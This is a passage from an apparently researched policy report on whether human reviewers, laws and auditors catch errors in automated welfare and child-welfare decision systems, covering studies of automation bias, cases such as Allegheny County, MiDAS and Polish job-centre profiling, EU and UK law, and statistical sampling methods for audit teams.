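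Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that participants' choices matched biased advice much more closely. The 528 participants were members of the US public recruited online. In each scenario they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers invented the recommendations to imitate AI systems with different degrees of racial bias.

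Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice for a well-paid job recommended only candidates of one race, about 90% of choices favoured that race. When the advice was less biased, participants' choices favoured that race at close to the rate in the advice. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

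The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing anyone worse. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that officials would accept nine out of ten wrong benefit decisions. Participants were also often inattentive, picking the unqualified candidate in 345 of the 2,300 scenarios (15%). The researchers discarded those results, then excluded others because of an error in some of the recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios to analyse.

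Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Civil servants who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

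None of these tasks closely resembles checking a benefit claim. Employers and lenders predict how someone will behave, whereas a benefits official usually has to establish a fact, such as what a claimant earned in March or whether she was living abroad. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that most research showing automation bias concerns this kind of factual diagnosis, for example by pilots and doctors, while most research showing algorithm aversion concerns predictions.

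The professionals' reluctance to follow advice in the Commission's experiment may therefore not carry over to benefit offices. But a benefits official, unlike the participants, can use a payslip to prove the computer wrong. The experiments more closely resemble work in job centres, where software estimates who will struggle to find a job.

### A glitch that tested child-welfare staff

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, statistical models have given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice, benefits and health. If the models predict an especially high risk that a child will be removed from home, the system flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

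The county later discovered that a fault had made some database searches return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. By recalculating the correct scores, researchers could see how screeners had responded to the wrong ones.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues first showed that the screeners were using the tool. In a fuller analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from after. With the tool, staff investigated 77% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%.

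The screeners did not follow the faulty scores blindly. The estimates published by Fogliato and colleagues, adjusted for the correct score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation, imply that the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was accurate. If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, the odds would have been lower.

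The flags influenced the staff more. A missing flag reduced the odds of an investigation by about 20%, and a mistaken flag roughly doubled them, although the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the staff showed slight automation bias when closing a case required a supervisor's approval, but overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

The main weakness is that the fault was not random. It replaced real entries with zeros, so it affected families with particular kinds of history, and screeners might have worried about those families whatever score they saw. The researchers also know what happened only in cases that staff investigated, so they cannot tell whether screeners were right to close the others.

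Even with these limits, this is better evidence about officials than the hiring experiments. The screeners were doing their normal job, with real consequences. Unlike the model, they could read the underlying records and knew what the caller had said. Their decisions also produced smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

### Deciding before seeing the score

In Douglas County, Colorado, child-welfare teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed whether to investigate, and reached their own view before they looked at a similar score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of team meetings that covered 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score and others to work without it.

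A high score changed the team's decision in just two cases. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 led a caseworker to take the uncertainty about a child's cuts more seriously.

The researchers found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions. But the sample is small, and the odds of investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The recordings are more convincing than the statistics because they show staff explaining why they were keeping to their original view.

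The researchers saw staff criticise a score only when it differed from their own judgement. Staff then argued that the model gave too much weight to old records or missed the context. They were right that it did not use the current report, but a team that always finds a reason to keep its first answer will also reject the model's advice when it is correct.

Asking officials to decide first therefore keeps the computer from swaying them, but makes the computer less useful. That trade-off may suit a benefit office when the software's answer could stop someone's income. Deciding first also takes time. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with several people in the room.

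### Michigan and Poland

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that searched for discrepancies between records and could find someone guilty of fraud without an official's involvement. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that MiDAS accused about 40,000 people.

When the state later reviewed its fraud findings, most of those the software had made alone turned out to be wrong, as did a large share of those in which staff had played some part. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, but it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to them. Cases were not assigned at random, and staff may have received those in which fraud was more likely.

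Most people could not, in practice, use the appeals that should have corrected these mistakes. Lawsuits and a change in the law eventually did more than individual reviews. The state settled one case in 2017, and a court approved another settlement in 2024 for US$20 million, equivalent to US$500 for each of the 40,000 people accused.

When Poland's job centres used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, an official took part in every decision. The category determined what help a person could get, and people in the third had no right to regular employment programmes. The system used fixed rules, although some researchers have mistaken it for AI.

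The software took eight answers from existing records, and an adviser entered another 16 during an interview. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that for the question about the main obstacle to finding work, the adviser had to fit the person's reply into one of 22 options. A hidden formula scored the answers and recommended a category, which the adviser could accept or change.

Advisers seldom changed the computer's answer. Early figures show overrides in just under 1 in 100 cases, while *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the figure below 4%. Advisers had to justify their choice only if they disagreed with the software. According to AlgorithmWatch, most also lacked the time to consider each result properly, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

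Advisers also could not have discovered the system's most serious fault from one person's file, although they could see when a category did not suit that person. The ministry had fixed in advance the share of people who would go into each category, even though the law required job centres to offer help that suited each person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents showing that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second category and 20% in each of the other two. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%.

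In some offices, the computer effectively decided, while in others advisers treated its answer as one part of a wider assessment. In *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system in the Journal of European Social Policy, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on advisers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental limitations of the person checking. The differences between the Polish offices support her argument, because their advisers all had the same software.

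### What reviewers need

The clearest difference between Allegheny County and the failures is that the county's screeners could compare a score with independent evidence, the caller's account. In Robodebt, the officer who handled Deanna Amato's file had nearly correct earnings figures, but the manual did not let the officer rely on them. The evidence also has to come from a different source. In Haryana, checking one government database against another could have repeated the mistake of listing a living pensioner as dead.

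Evidence helps officials only if they have time to read it. De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too heavily on a computer. The Douglas County teams had 12 minutes, far more than officials who have less than a minute for each decision.

Officials also need the authority to act on what they find. Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change a result even when they know it is wrong. Requiring a supervisor's approval is less of an obstacle, as long as supervisors sometimes give it. In Allegheny County, staff still closed 23% of the cases that warranted a flag.

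Giving officials the authority to overrule software achieves little if using it is risky. The Polish rule made it easy to agree with the software and laborious to disagree, as did Telangana's rule that officials give reasons and evidence for departing from it. Agencies could remove this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases, or by checking a sample of accepted results as closely as they check overrides. In Douglas County, where staff felt free to disagree, one team still worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score".

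Feedback is the least developed of these conditions. In interviews after the experiment, professionals told Gaudeul and her colleagues that they rarely learned whether a decision made with AI had been right. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

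In a benefit office, that would mean telling an official when a tribunal overturns a decision she approved. But appeals alone would give her a distorted picture, so she would also need results from cases nobody had challenged.

Experience may help too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made screening decisions before the tool arrived. The less experienced workers did not necessarily make more mistakes, since the scores were often informative. But an agency with high staff turnover will gradually lose the people who know how to do the job without the software.

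The evidence for training is weaker. In the résumé experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13 percentage points more likely to choose against the stereotype, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

No study here changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. Wagner et al. (2025) similarly ask what options, data, time and liability a reviewer has. A law that only requires a human reviewer does not guarantee any of these conditions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticises governments for relying on such requirements.

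### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Managers can easily count how often officials change the computer's result, and Dedyaev uses this frequency to judge whether human oversight is nominal. A low rate is a useful warning sign, but it is not proof on its own, because it could mean either that the software works or that nobody is checking.

The override rate combines three unknown quantities. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong results that officials correct, and *f* the share of right results that they mistakenly change. Then:

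override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Many combinations give the same answer. Suppose three offices each review 1,000 results and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong results that officials correct | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right results that officials change | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong results after review | 0 | 180 | 40 |

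A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell how well officials catch the software's mistakes. The same rate could come from an office with good software and excellent reviewers, an office with bad software whose officials miss nine mistakes out of ten, or an office whose reviewers double the number of errors.

AlgorithmWatch reports that in a Polish government evaluation, 80% of job centres said the profiling system should change, and 44% said it was useless in their day-to-day work. Satisfaction with the system's results is therefore unlikely to explain why these offices overrode so few of them.

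The recorded override rate can also be too low. Some Polish advisers chose answers during the interview that would produce the category they wanted, then accepted the software's recommendation, so the records showed agreement. To find these hidden overrides, an agency has to compare the answers with what the person said, or look for advisers who repeatedly edit answers before accepting a result.

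A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one, because officials may be catching many errors or may dislike the software and ignore good advice. Where staff decide before seeing the computer's answer, as in Douglas County, frequent agreement may only mean that the staff and the software used the same history.

### Testing the reviewers

An agency can plant mistakes to measure how many its officials catch. Testers prepare files for invented claimants, give each file a wrong result, and mix them into the normal queue. They know the right answers, so they can count how many results the officials correct. The files must look ordinary, and the agency must block them before they trigger a payment or a letter.

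Suppose officials correct 10 of 100 planted errors and normally override 2% of the software's results. If they almost never change a correct result, and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the software is wrong in about 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 20%, of cases, as in Office B. If they had corrected 95 of the 100, the same calculation would give an error rate of about 2%, close to Office A's.

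A test of 100 files gives only a rough estimate. If officials correct 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, which would put the software's error rate between roughly 11% and 40%. Even 11% would be alarming. At 30 minutes a file, the test would take 50 hours of officials' time, plus the time to prepare realistic cases.

Planted errors test only whether officials catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to include. A blind second review can find other kinds. The agency draws finished cases at random and gives the original evidence to another official, who decides each case without seeing the computer's answer or the first official's decision. Two competent people can disagree about a difficult case, so when the decisions differ, a more senior official works out which is right.

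If this process confirmed 36 errors among 200 finished cases, about 18% of the office's decisions would be wrong after review, give or take roughly five percentage points. A 2% override rate would then suggest that officials were reviewing cases in name only. If the process found no errors, the low override rate would be reassuring. The second reviews would take 100 hours, a third of the weekly total for ten officers with 30 productive hours each.

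Neither test alone shows why officials miss errors. They may be deferring to the computer, or the files may be difficult. To find out, the agency could give the same planted files to two randomly chosen groups of officials and show the computer's answer to only one group. If the group that saw the answer missed many more errors, seeing it would be causing the extra misses, and the agency could hide the answer until officials had recorded their own view. The same comparison would work for staff who check an AI auditor's findings.

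Blind reviewers can still make the same mistake as the people they are checking, as two Robodebt officers following the same manual would have. Lawyers therefore need to work out the right answer for some of the test cases from the legislation rather than the agency's manual.

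## Do legal duties and outside watchdogs make up for missing checks?

Legal duties and outside watchdogs make up for only part of the missing checks. EU and British law let people insist on human involvement in some automated decisions, but neither sets a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum time per case. Courts, ombudsmen and auditors can find systemic errors that a caseworker looking at one file would miss, but often only after thousands of people have lost money.

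### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping a benefit or claiming a debt does. The right applies whether the system uses AI or fixed rules.

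Governments have a broad exception that lets an agency automate the whole decision if national or EU law authorises this and provides suitable safeguards. A common safeguard is the right to have an official review the decision afterwards, which Green found in 12 of the laws and bills he surveyed.

The article also doesn't apply to a decision if the agency gives an official a real part in it. In their guidance, European regulators call for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

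In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a gap in these rules. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

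The same reasoning could apply to a benefit office that relies on a risk score. Polish job-centre advisers changed fewer than 4% of the computer's categories, so they probably drew strongly on those categories. The Dutch childcare officials are a harder case, because they left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the cases the model selected, and the court set no percentage. According to Green, several guidance documents treat very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. That test would also flag offices where officials often agree with the software because it is accurate.

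Article 22 does not oblige an agency to hire enough reviewers. If the agency with ten officers had them sign off 20,000 decisions a week, at 54 seconds each, a court might well find that their involvement was not meaningful. The agency could then ask parliament to authorise full automation, and review only the cases of people who object.

The officers can keep up with reviews only while few people object. If 2% of the 20,000 people objected, half-hour reviews would take 200 of the officers' 300 weekly hours. If 5% objected, the reviews would take 500 hours and a backlog would grow.

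### The AI Act's duties, now postponed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes more specific duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide whether people receive or keep essential benefits. The act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The same law in Australia would therefore not have applied to Robodebt's averaging, but the act would probably apply to a model like the Dutch one.

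Three of its articles bear directly on human oversight:

- Under Article 14, suppliers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it.
- Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.
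- Under Article 27, a public body must assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong.

The words "necessary support" are the closest the act comes to a staffing requirement. A regulator could argue that an official with 54 seconds per case lacks that support. But the act sets no ratio of staff to decisions. The only number it fixes is for biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

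These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026, moved their starting date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities already using a system by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly first. The same grace period covers further copies of the unchanged design. A benefits model running today could therefore run for more than three and a half years before these duties apply to the agency using it.

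Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Suppliers that follow official European standards can presume that they meet the act's requirements. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. The missing standards are a fair reason to give suppliers more time, but a weaker reason to postpone Article 26, because an agency does not need a technical standard to give its reviewers training and authority.

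The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened two related duties. Organisations that use AI must still support their staff in learning about it, but they do not have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. For the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27, agencies can now reuse parts of their data protection assessment and will get a standard questionnaire. This saves scarce staff time but also makes it easier to complete the form without examining the system, and the assessment is only useful if someone examines the system before launch.

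### Britain's change of approach in 2025

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations previously needed a specific exception to make a significant decision by software alone. They can now generally do so, although tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

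The 2025 act is clearer than the old article about what counts as human involvement. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it, and ministers can issue regulations on what that means. HM Revenue & Customs said in 2025 that its child benefit suspensions were not automated decisions because staff stopped each payment by hand. Under the new wording, it would have to show that those staff played a meaningful part in the decisions.

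But little would have changed for the families if HMRC had lost that argument. HMRC would have had to give them an explanation and a review on request, but the act would not have required it to check payroll records before stopping their payments. Like the GDPR, the act sets no staffing level.

### Do these laws make bad systems look safe?

Green argues that laws of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 official documents, including laws, bills and guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful. Ten concern risk tools used in American courts and child welfare, so the counts are not representative of laws worldwide, but his argument does not depend on the counts.

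There is evidence that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overridden advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Several experiments found that explaining a model's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. The task is also odd, because agencies adopt software on the grounds that it judges better than their staff, then expect the same staff to spot its mistakes.

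If the reviewers offer little protection, Green argues, requiring them gives a flawed system undeserved approval. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that is not allowed to change any has no purpose.

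The reviewers are also easy to blame when a system fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. He had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he was among those responsible for using it.

Green would require a public justification before an agency adopts a system. Some uses would be banned outright. For the others, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the software has proved in tests:

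| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable software | Mainly people, with software only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| Reliable software | Mainly software | Mainly people, with software only where research shows a benefit |

If the plan relied on human reviewers, the agency would have to show that they could do the job. It would test the arrangement first on members of the public and then on officials, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already works this way for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council has discussed it at a public meeting and approved it.

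Robodebt shows how a legal duty to publish could help. The Australian Council of Social Service explained the fault in income averaging within months of the full launch. If the law had required Human Services to publish its method beforehand, the council and other welfare groups could have raised the same objection before the department sent any letters.

Defenders of human review can point to a study of Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff resisted many faulty scores. Green mentions it as an exception, but he probably overstates how poor reviewers are in general, because much of his other evidence concerns predictions of crime rather than facts that staff could check against a payslip. An agency whose staff can catch errors would still pass the test he proposes.

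A more serious objection is that the people who approve a system depend on what the agency tells them. Neither the Cabinet submission for Robodebt nor the pilot results behind HMRC's travel-data scheme described the process that officials later ran. Publishing the approved plan would help, because outsiders could compare it with the letters people received, but they could do this only after some letters had arrived.

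Elected bodies may also want a harsh system. The second Dutch inquiry included the legislature among the institutions it found blind to people and the law. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) writes that preventive procedures, tribunals and courts have all failed to deal with automated welfare systems in different countries. He cites research that partly blames strong political pressure to attach conditions to benefits. He is also sceptical of relying on pre-launch checks where governments make welfare decisions in bulk.

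Approval before launch can also go out of date. Australia's system for cancelling unemployment payments matched the law until parliament changed one word of it in 2022. Green's proposed monitoring would track how officials use the software, so it might not reveal that the law had changed.

Testing a system before launch can take much less staff time than checking its decisions afterwards. If the ten officers spent three months only on testing a new system, they would use 3,900 hours (13 weeks at 300 hours a week), less than half the 10,000 hours needed to check one week's decisions. An agency with few reviewers therefore has more reason than most to have them test the system before launch.

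### What courts, ombudsmen and auditors can inspect

A court can strike down a rule, as South Africa's High Court did with the checks on the country's relief grant. But a court has to wait for someone to sue, and it mostly sees the evidence the two sides bring.

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on a challenge by civil society groups to SyRI, a Dutch system that linked records from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not verify how SyRI worked. The court treated this secrecy as a reason to rule against the state. It held that the SyRI law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life, and that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough.

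The court accepted that the government could use new technology against fraud, and it did not require an official to review every risk report. Any replacement would need safeguards that let people find out about and challenge the use of their data. The judges also objected that no independent body examined in advance whether each project was necessary and proportionate. Green proposed something close to this kind of advance review the following year. The government did not appeal the ruling.

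An ombudsman can open an investigation without waiting for a lawsuit, ask for internal documents and interview officials, but can only recommend changes. After officials misled Australia's Ombudsman about Robodebt, the Royal Commission into the scheme proposed a legal duty for department heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman. It also proposed that the Ombudsman gain an extra power to obtain information, matching one the Auditor-General has, and keep a log of dealings with the department under investigation. In the EU, the amended AI Act will let equality bodies and similar authorities obtain a system's documentation through the regulator, which must request it from the supplier or the agency if necessary.

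National audit offices can examine several agencies at once and compare them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a checklist covering governance, data and models, privacy, and computer security. Only three met all the basic requirements. Some agencies had not checked for bias, and some had a supplier design or manage the algorithm but kept too little control over it. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it cannot be used to estimate the failure rate across the Dutch government. But the audit shows that auditors can find weaknesses before a scandal draws attention to them. However, the checklist tests how well an agency controls its algorithm, and a well-controlled algorithm can still apply an unlawful rule.

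Public registers are supposed to show outsiders which AI systems there are to inspect. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems. Only about 5% appeared in the national algorithm register, which agencies had no legal duty to use. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The gap between the systems in use and those registered may be larger, since the count relied on what the organisations reported.

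Since 2024, Britain has required central departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. There is no independent count of the tools in use, so nobody can calculate what share of them had records. Departments can also leave out details an expert would need, as the Department for Work and Pensions did when it withheld the design of its model for benefit advances.

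### How late outside bodies arrive

| Outside body | System | Delay | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Ombudsman | Robodebt | 7 months from full launch | Scheme continued for over two more years |
| Australian Federal Court | Robodebt | 3 years 2 months from full launch | Government had abandoned the method 8 days earlier |
| The Hague District Court | SyRI | About 6 years from the law | Court struck down the law |
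| Dutch data protection authority | Childcare risk model | About 7 years | Model had stopped |
| Australian Ombudsman | Cancelled unemployment payments | About 3 years | Cancellations had paused |
| UK National Audit Office | Child benefit travel data | About 1 year | HMRC had restarted with new checks |
| Australian Ombudsman | Aged-care assessments | Almost 1 year | Assessors still had no override |

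The courts had somewhat more influence than the dates alone show. The Australian government gave up averaging while Deanna Amato's case was pending, and it would have had less reason to do so without her lawsuit. The threat of a critical report can also make an agency act before publication.

The earliest investigations did little good. Australia's Ombudsman reported on Robodebt before most of the people it would harm had received a letter, and the Dutch deputy ombudsman looked into the childcare risk model in its first year, but both relied heavily on what the agencies told them. An early investigation is therefore useful only if the watchdog can obtain the rules, legal advice and case data for itself, and has staff who understand them.

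### The Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation

In July 2023 the Royal Commission asked the Australian government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, how they use automation. Departments would also let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms.

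It also asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The audits would cover technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. The list does not mention legality, although Robodebt's central fault was that it was illegal. An auditor testing for fairness would probably have noticed the false debts anyway, and publishing the business rules would have let outside lawyers compare them with the statute. Neither recommendation would require an official to take part in each decision.

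According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government's response later that year described a framework that would be "clear and transparent" while keeping the speed and cost benefits of automation. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records meetings with 46 interested parties and more than 40 written submissions. The department said it would use this feedback to carry out the first recommendation. It did not mention the auditing body there, though its consultation paper had referred to both the recommendation and the body. Its summary of the results, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), still described the department as "considering the development" of a framework.

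Some smaller safeguards have appeared in the meantime. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts government bills, warns agencies that Senate committees will question any clause allowing software to make discretionary decisions and will ask whether the agency consulted the Attorney-General's Department. This scrutiny applies to new legislation, so it would miss a department that automates a decision without asking parliament, as Human Services did in 2015.

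Three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government announced the framework again. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work, which is one of several AI safety priorities published in July 2026. In September, however, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government had not committed to introducing safeguards. The government has promised a framework but has not enacted binding rules.

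Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let officials override high-risk decisions and give people a fast right to review. The summary by OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), also lists risk assessments before launch, a public register, and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The audits would carry out the second recommendation by expanding an existing body. OPAX lists no progress since Chaney introduced the bill, and bills from independent members rarely pass without government support.

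Carney concludes that, after Australia's other reforms since Robodebt, people once again have adequate ways to correct a wrong decision about themselves, but that the reforms neglect systemic harm. He tests them by imagining another faulty system and asking how people would discover that software was involved, how they could get a review, how one person's success would lead to a wider correction, and whether the government would have to fix the fault once it was exposed. In Robodebt, a successful appeal to the tribunal corrected one person's debt but left the method in use.

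## Which cases should a small audit team examine?

A small audit team should choose some cases at random and spend the rest of its time on the cases most likely to be wrong. Random checks show how often the system makes mistakes, while targeted checks let the team correct more mistakes per hour. A team that makes only targeted checks cannot tell what it is missing, and if it uses its own past results to choose cases, it can end up checking the same people repeatedly.

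### Correcting cases and measuring errors

When officials can review only a few percent of decisions, their corrections barely change the number of wrong ones. If they choose cases at random, the share of decisions still wrong afterwards is:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *e*)*cf*

Here *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong before review, and *c* is now the share of cases that officials review. Within those cases, *d* is the share of errors they correct and *f* is the share of correct decisions they make wrong. The first term measures the errors that remain, and the second measures the errors reviewers introduce.

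Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, 10% of them wrong, and its ten officers can properly check 600, or 3%. The officers correct half of the wrong decisions they check but wrongly change 5% of the correct ones. The error rate after review is then 9.985%, calculated as 0.10 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.50) + 0.90 × 0.03 × 0.05.

The 600 files contain about 60 errors, of which the officers correct 30. They also wrongly change 27 of the 540 correct results. A week's work therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 1,997. Perfect reviewers would reduce it only to 1,940.

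If the system were more accurate, the same officers would add more errors than they removed. With 5% of decisions wrong, they would fix 15 and change about 28 correct decisions to wrong ones.

The officers can achieve far more by finding out why decisions go wrong. Suppose they trace errors in 15 of the 600 cases to one faulty rule. That is 2.5% of the sample, so the rule probably produces about 500 wrong decisions a week, though the true number could plausibly be from 280 to 820. At 500 a week, repairing the rule would prevent more errors in one week than the reviews in the first example would remove in three years.

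### What 600 random checks reveal

If auditors find errors in 10% of 600 randomly chosen cases, the true rate is probably within about 2.4 percentage points of that. The usual formula for the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of cases checked. The 1.96 makes the range wide enough to contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

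The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many cases auditors check, not on the share of all cases they check, unless that share is large. A sample of 600 is about as informative for an agency with two million decisions as for one with 20,000. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks.

If the auditors find no errors in their sample, the agency could still be making some. With a true error rate of 0.5%, the auditors would have about a 5% chance of drawing 600 correct cases, so the rate is probably below 0.5%. That would still allow up to 100 wrong decisions a week in this agency.

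Rare faults are harder to catch. A fault that affects 0.1% of cases harms about 20 people a week, but it has only a 45% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. The chance that it appears at least twice, which might lead someone to suspect a pattern, is about 12%.

| Random checks | Margin if 10% are wrong | Highest likely error rate if none are wrong | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.1% of cases |
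|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | ±8.0 points | 5.4% | 5% |
| 600 | ±2.4 points | 0.5% | 45% |
| 2,400 | ±1.2 points | 0.12% | 91% |

Ten officers working at the pace of Britain's Targeted Case Review, which examines existing Universal Credit claims, could finish the 54 checks in a week. The 2,400 checks would take four weeks at half an hour per case. An agency with very few staff can combine its weekly samples to get a useful answer after a few months, as long as the system does not change during that time.

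All these figures rest on the assumption that auditors recognise errors. The officers in the first example would report 57 errors, of which 30 would be real and 27 would be correct decisions. Their estimate of 9.5% would look accurate only because these 27 false alarms nearly offset the real errors they missed. Almost half the cases on their list would mislead anyone looking for the cause of the errors. Auditors can also share a wrong assumption with the people they check, as Australian reviewers did when they took automatic benefit cancellations to be lawful.

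### Small groups need their own samples

A simple random sample contains few cases from any small group. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 decisions concern self-employed claimants. On average, the 600 sampled cases would include only 12 of these decisions, too few to measure the error rate for that group.

The remedy is stratified sampling, in which auditors divide the cases into groups and draw a separate random sample from each. They might check 200 of the 400 self-employed claimants and 400 of the other 19,600. If a fault harms 20 people a week, all self-employed, the auditors would expect to find about ten of them. In a simple random sample of 600 cases, they would probably find one or none.

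The auditors must then adjust for having oversampled the small group, by applying each group's error rate to the whole group. Suppose they find errors in 60 of the 200 self-employed cases (30%) and 38 of the 400 others (9.5%). Since 30% of 400 is 120 and 9.5% of 19,600 is 1,862, they would estimate 1,982 wrong decisions in 20,000, or 9.9%. Without the adjustment, they would get 98 errors in 600 cases, or 16.3%, which is far too high. Oversampling slightly widens the margin of error on the overall rate, from about 2.4 points to 2.8.

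Stratification helps only if someone has thought of the right groups and the records identify them. For software that applies fixed rules, a sensible way to start is to list the branches the program can follow, such as the one for people with two employers, and check some cases from each.

### How American states sample benefit decisions

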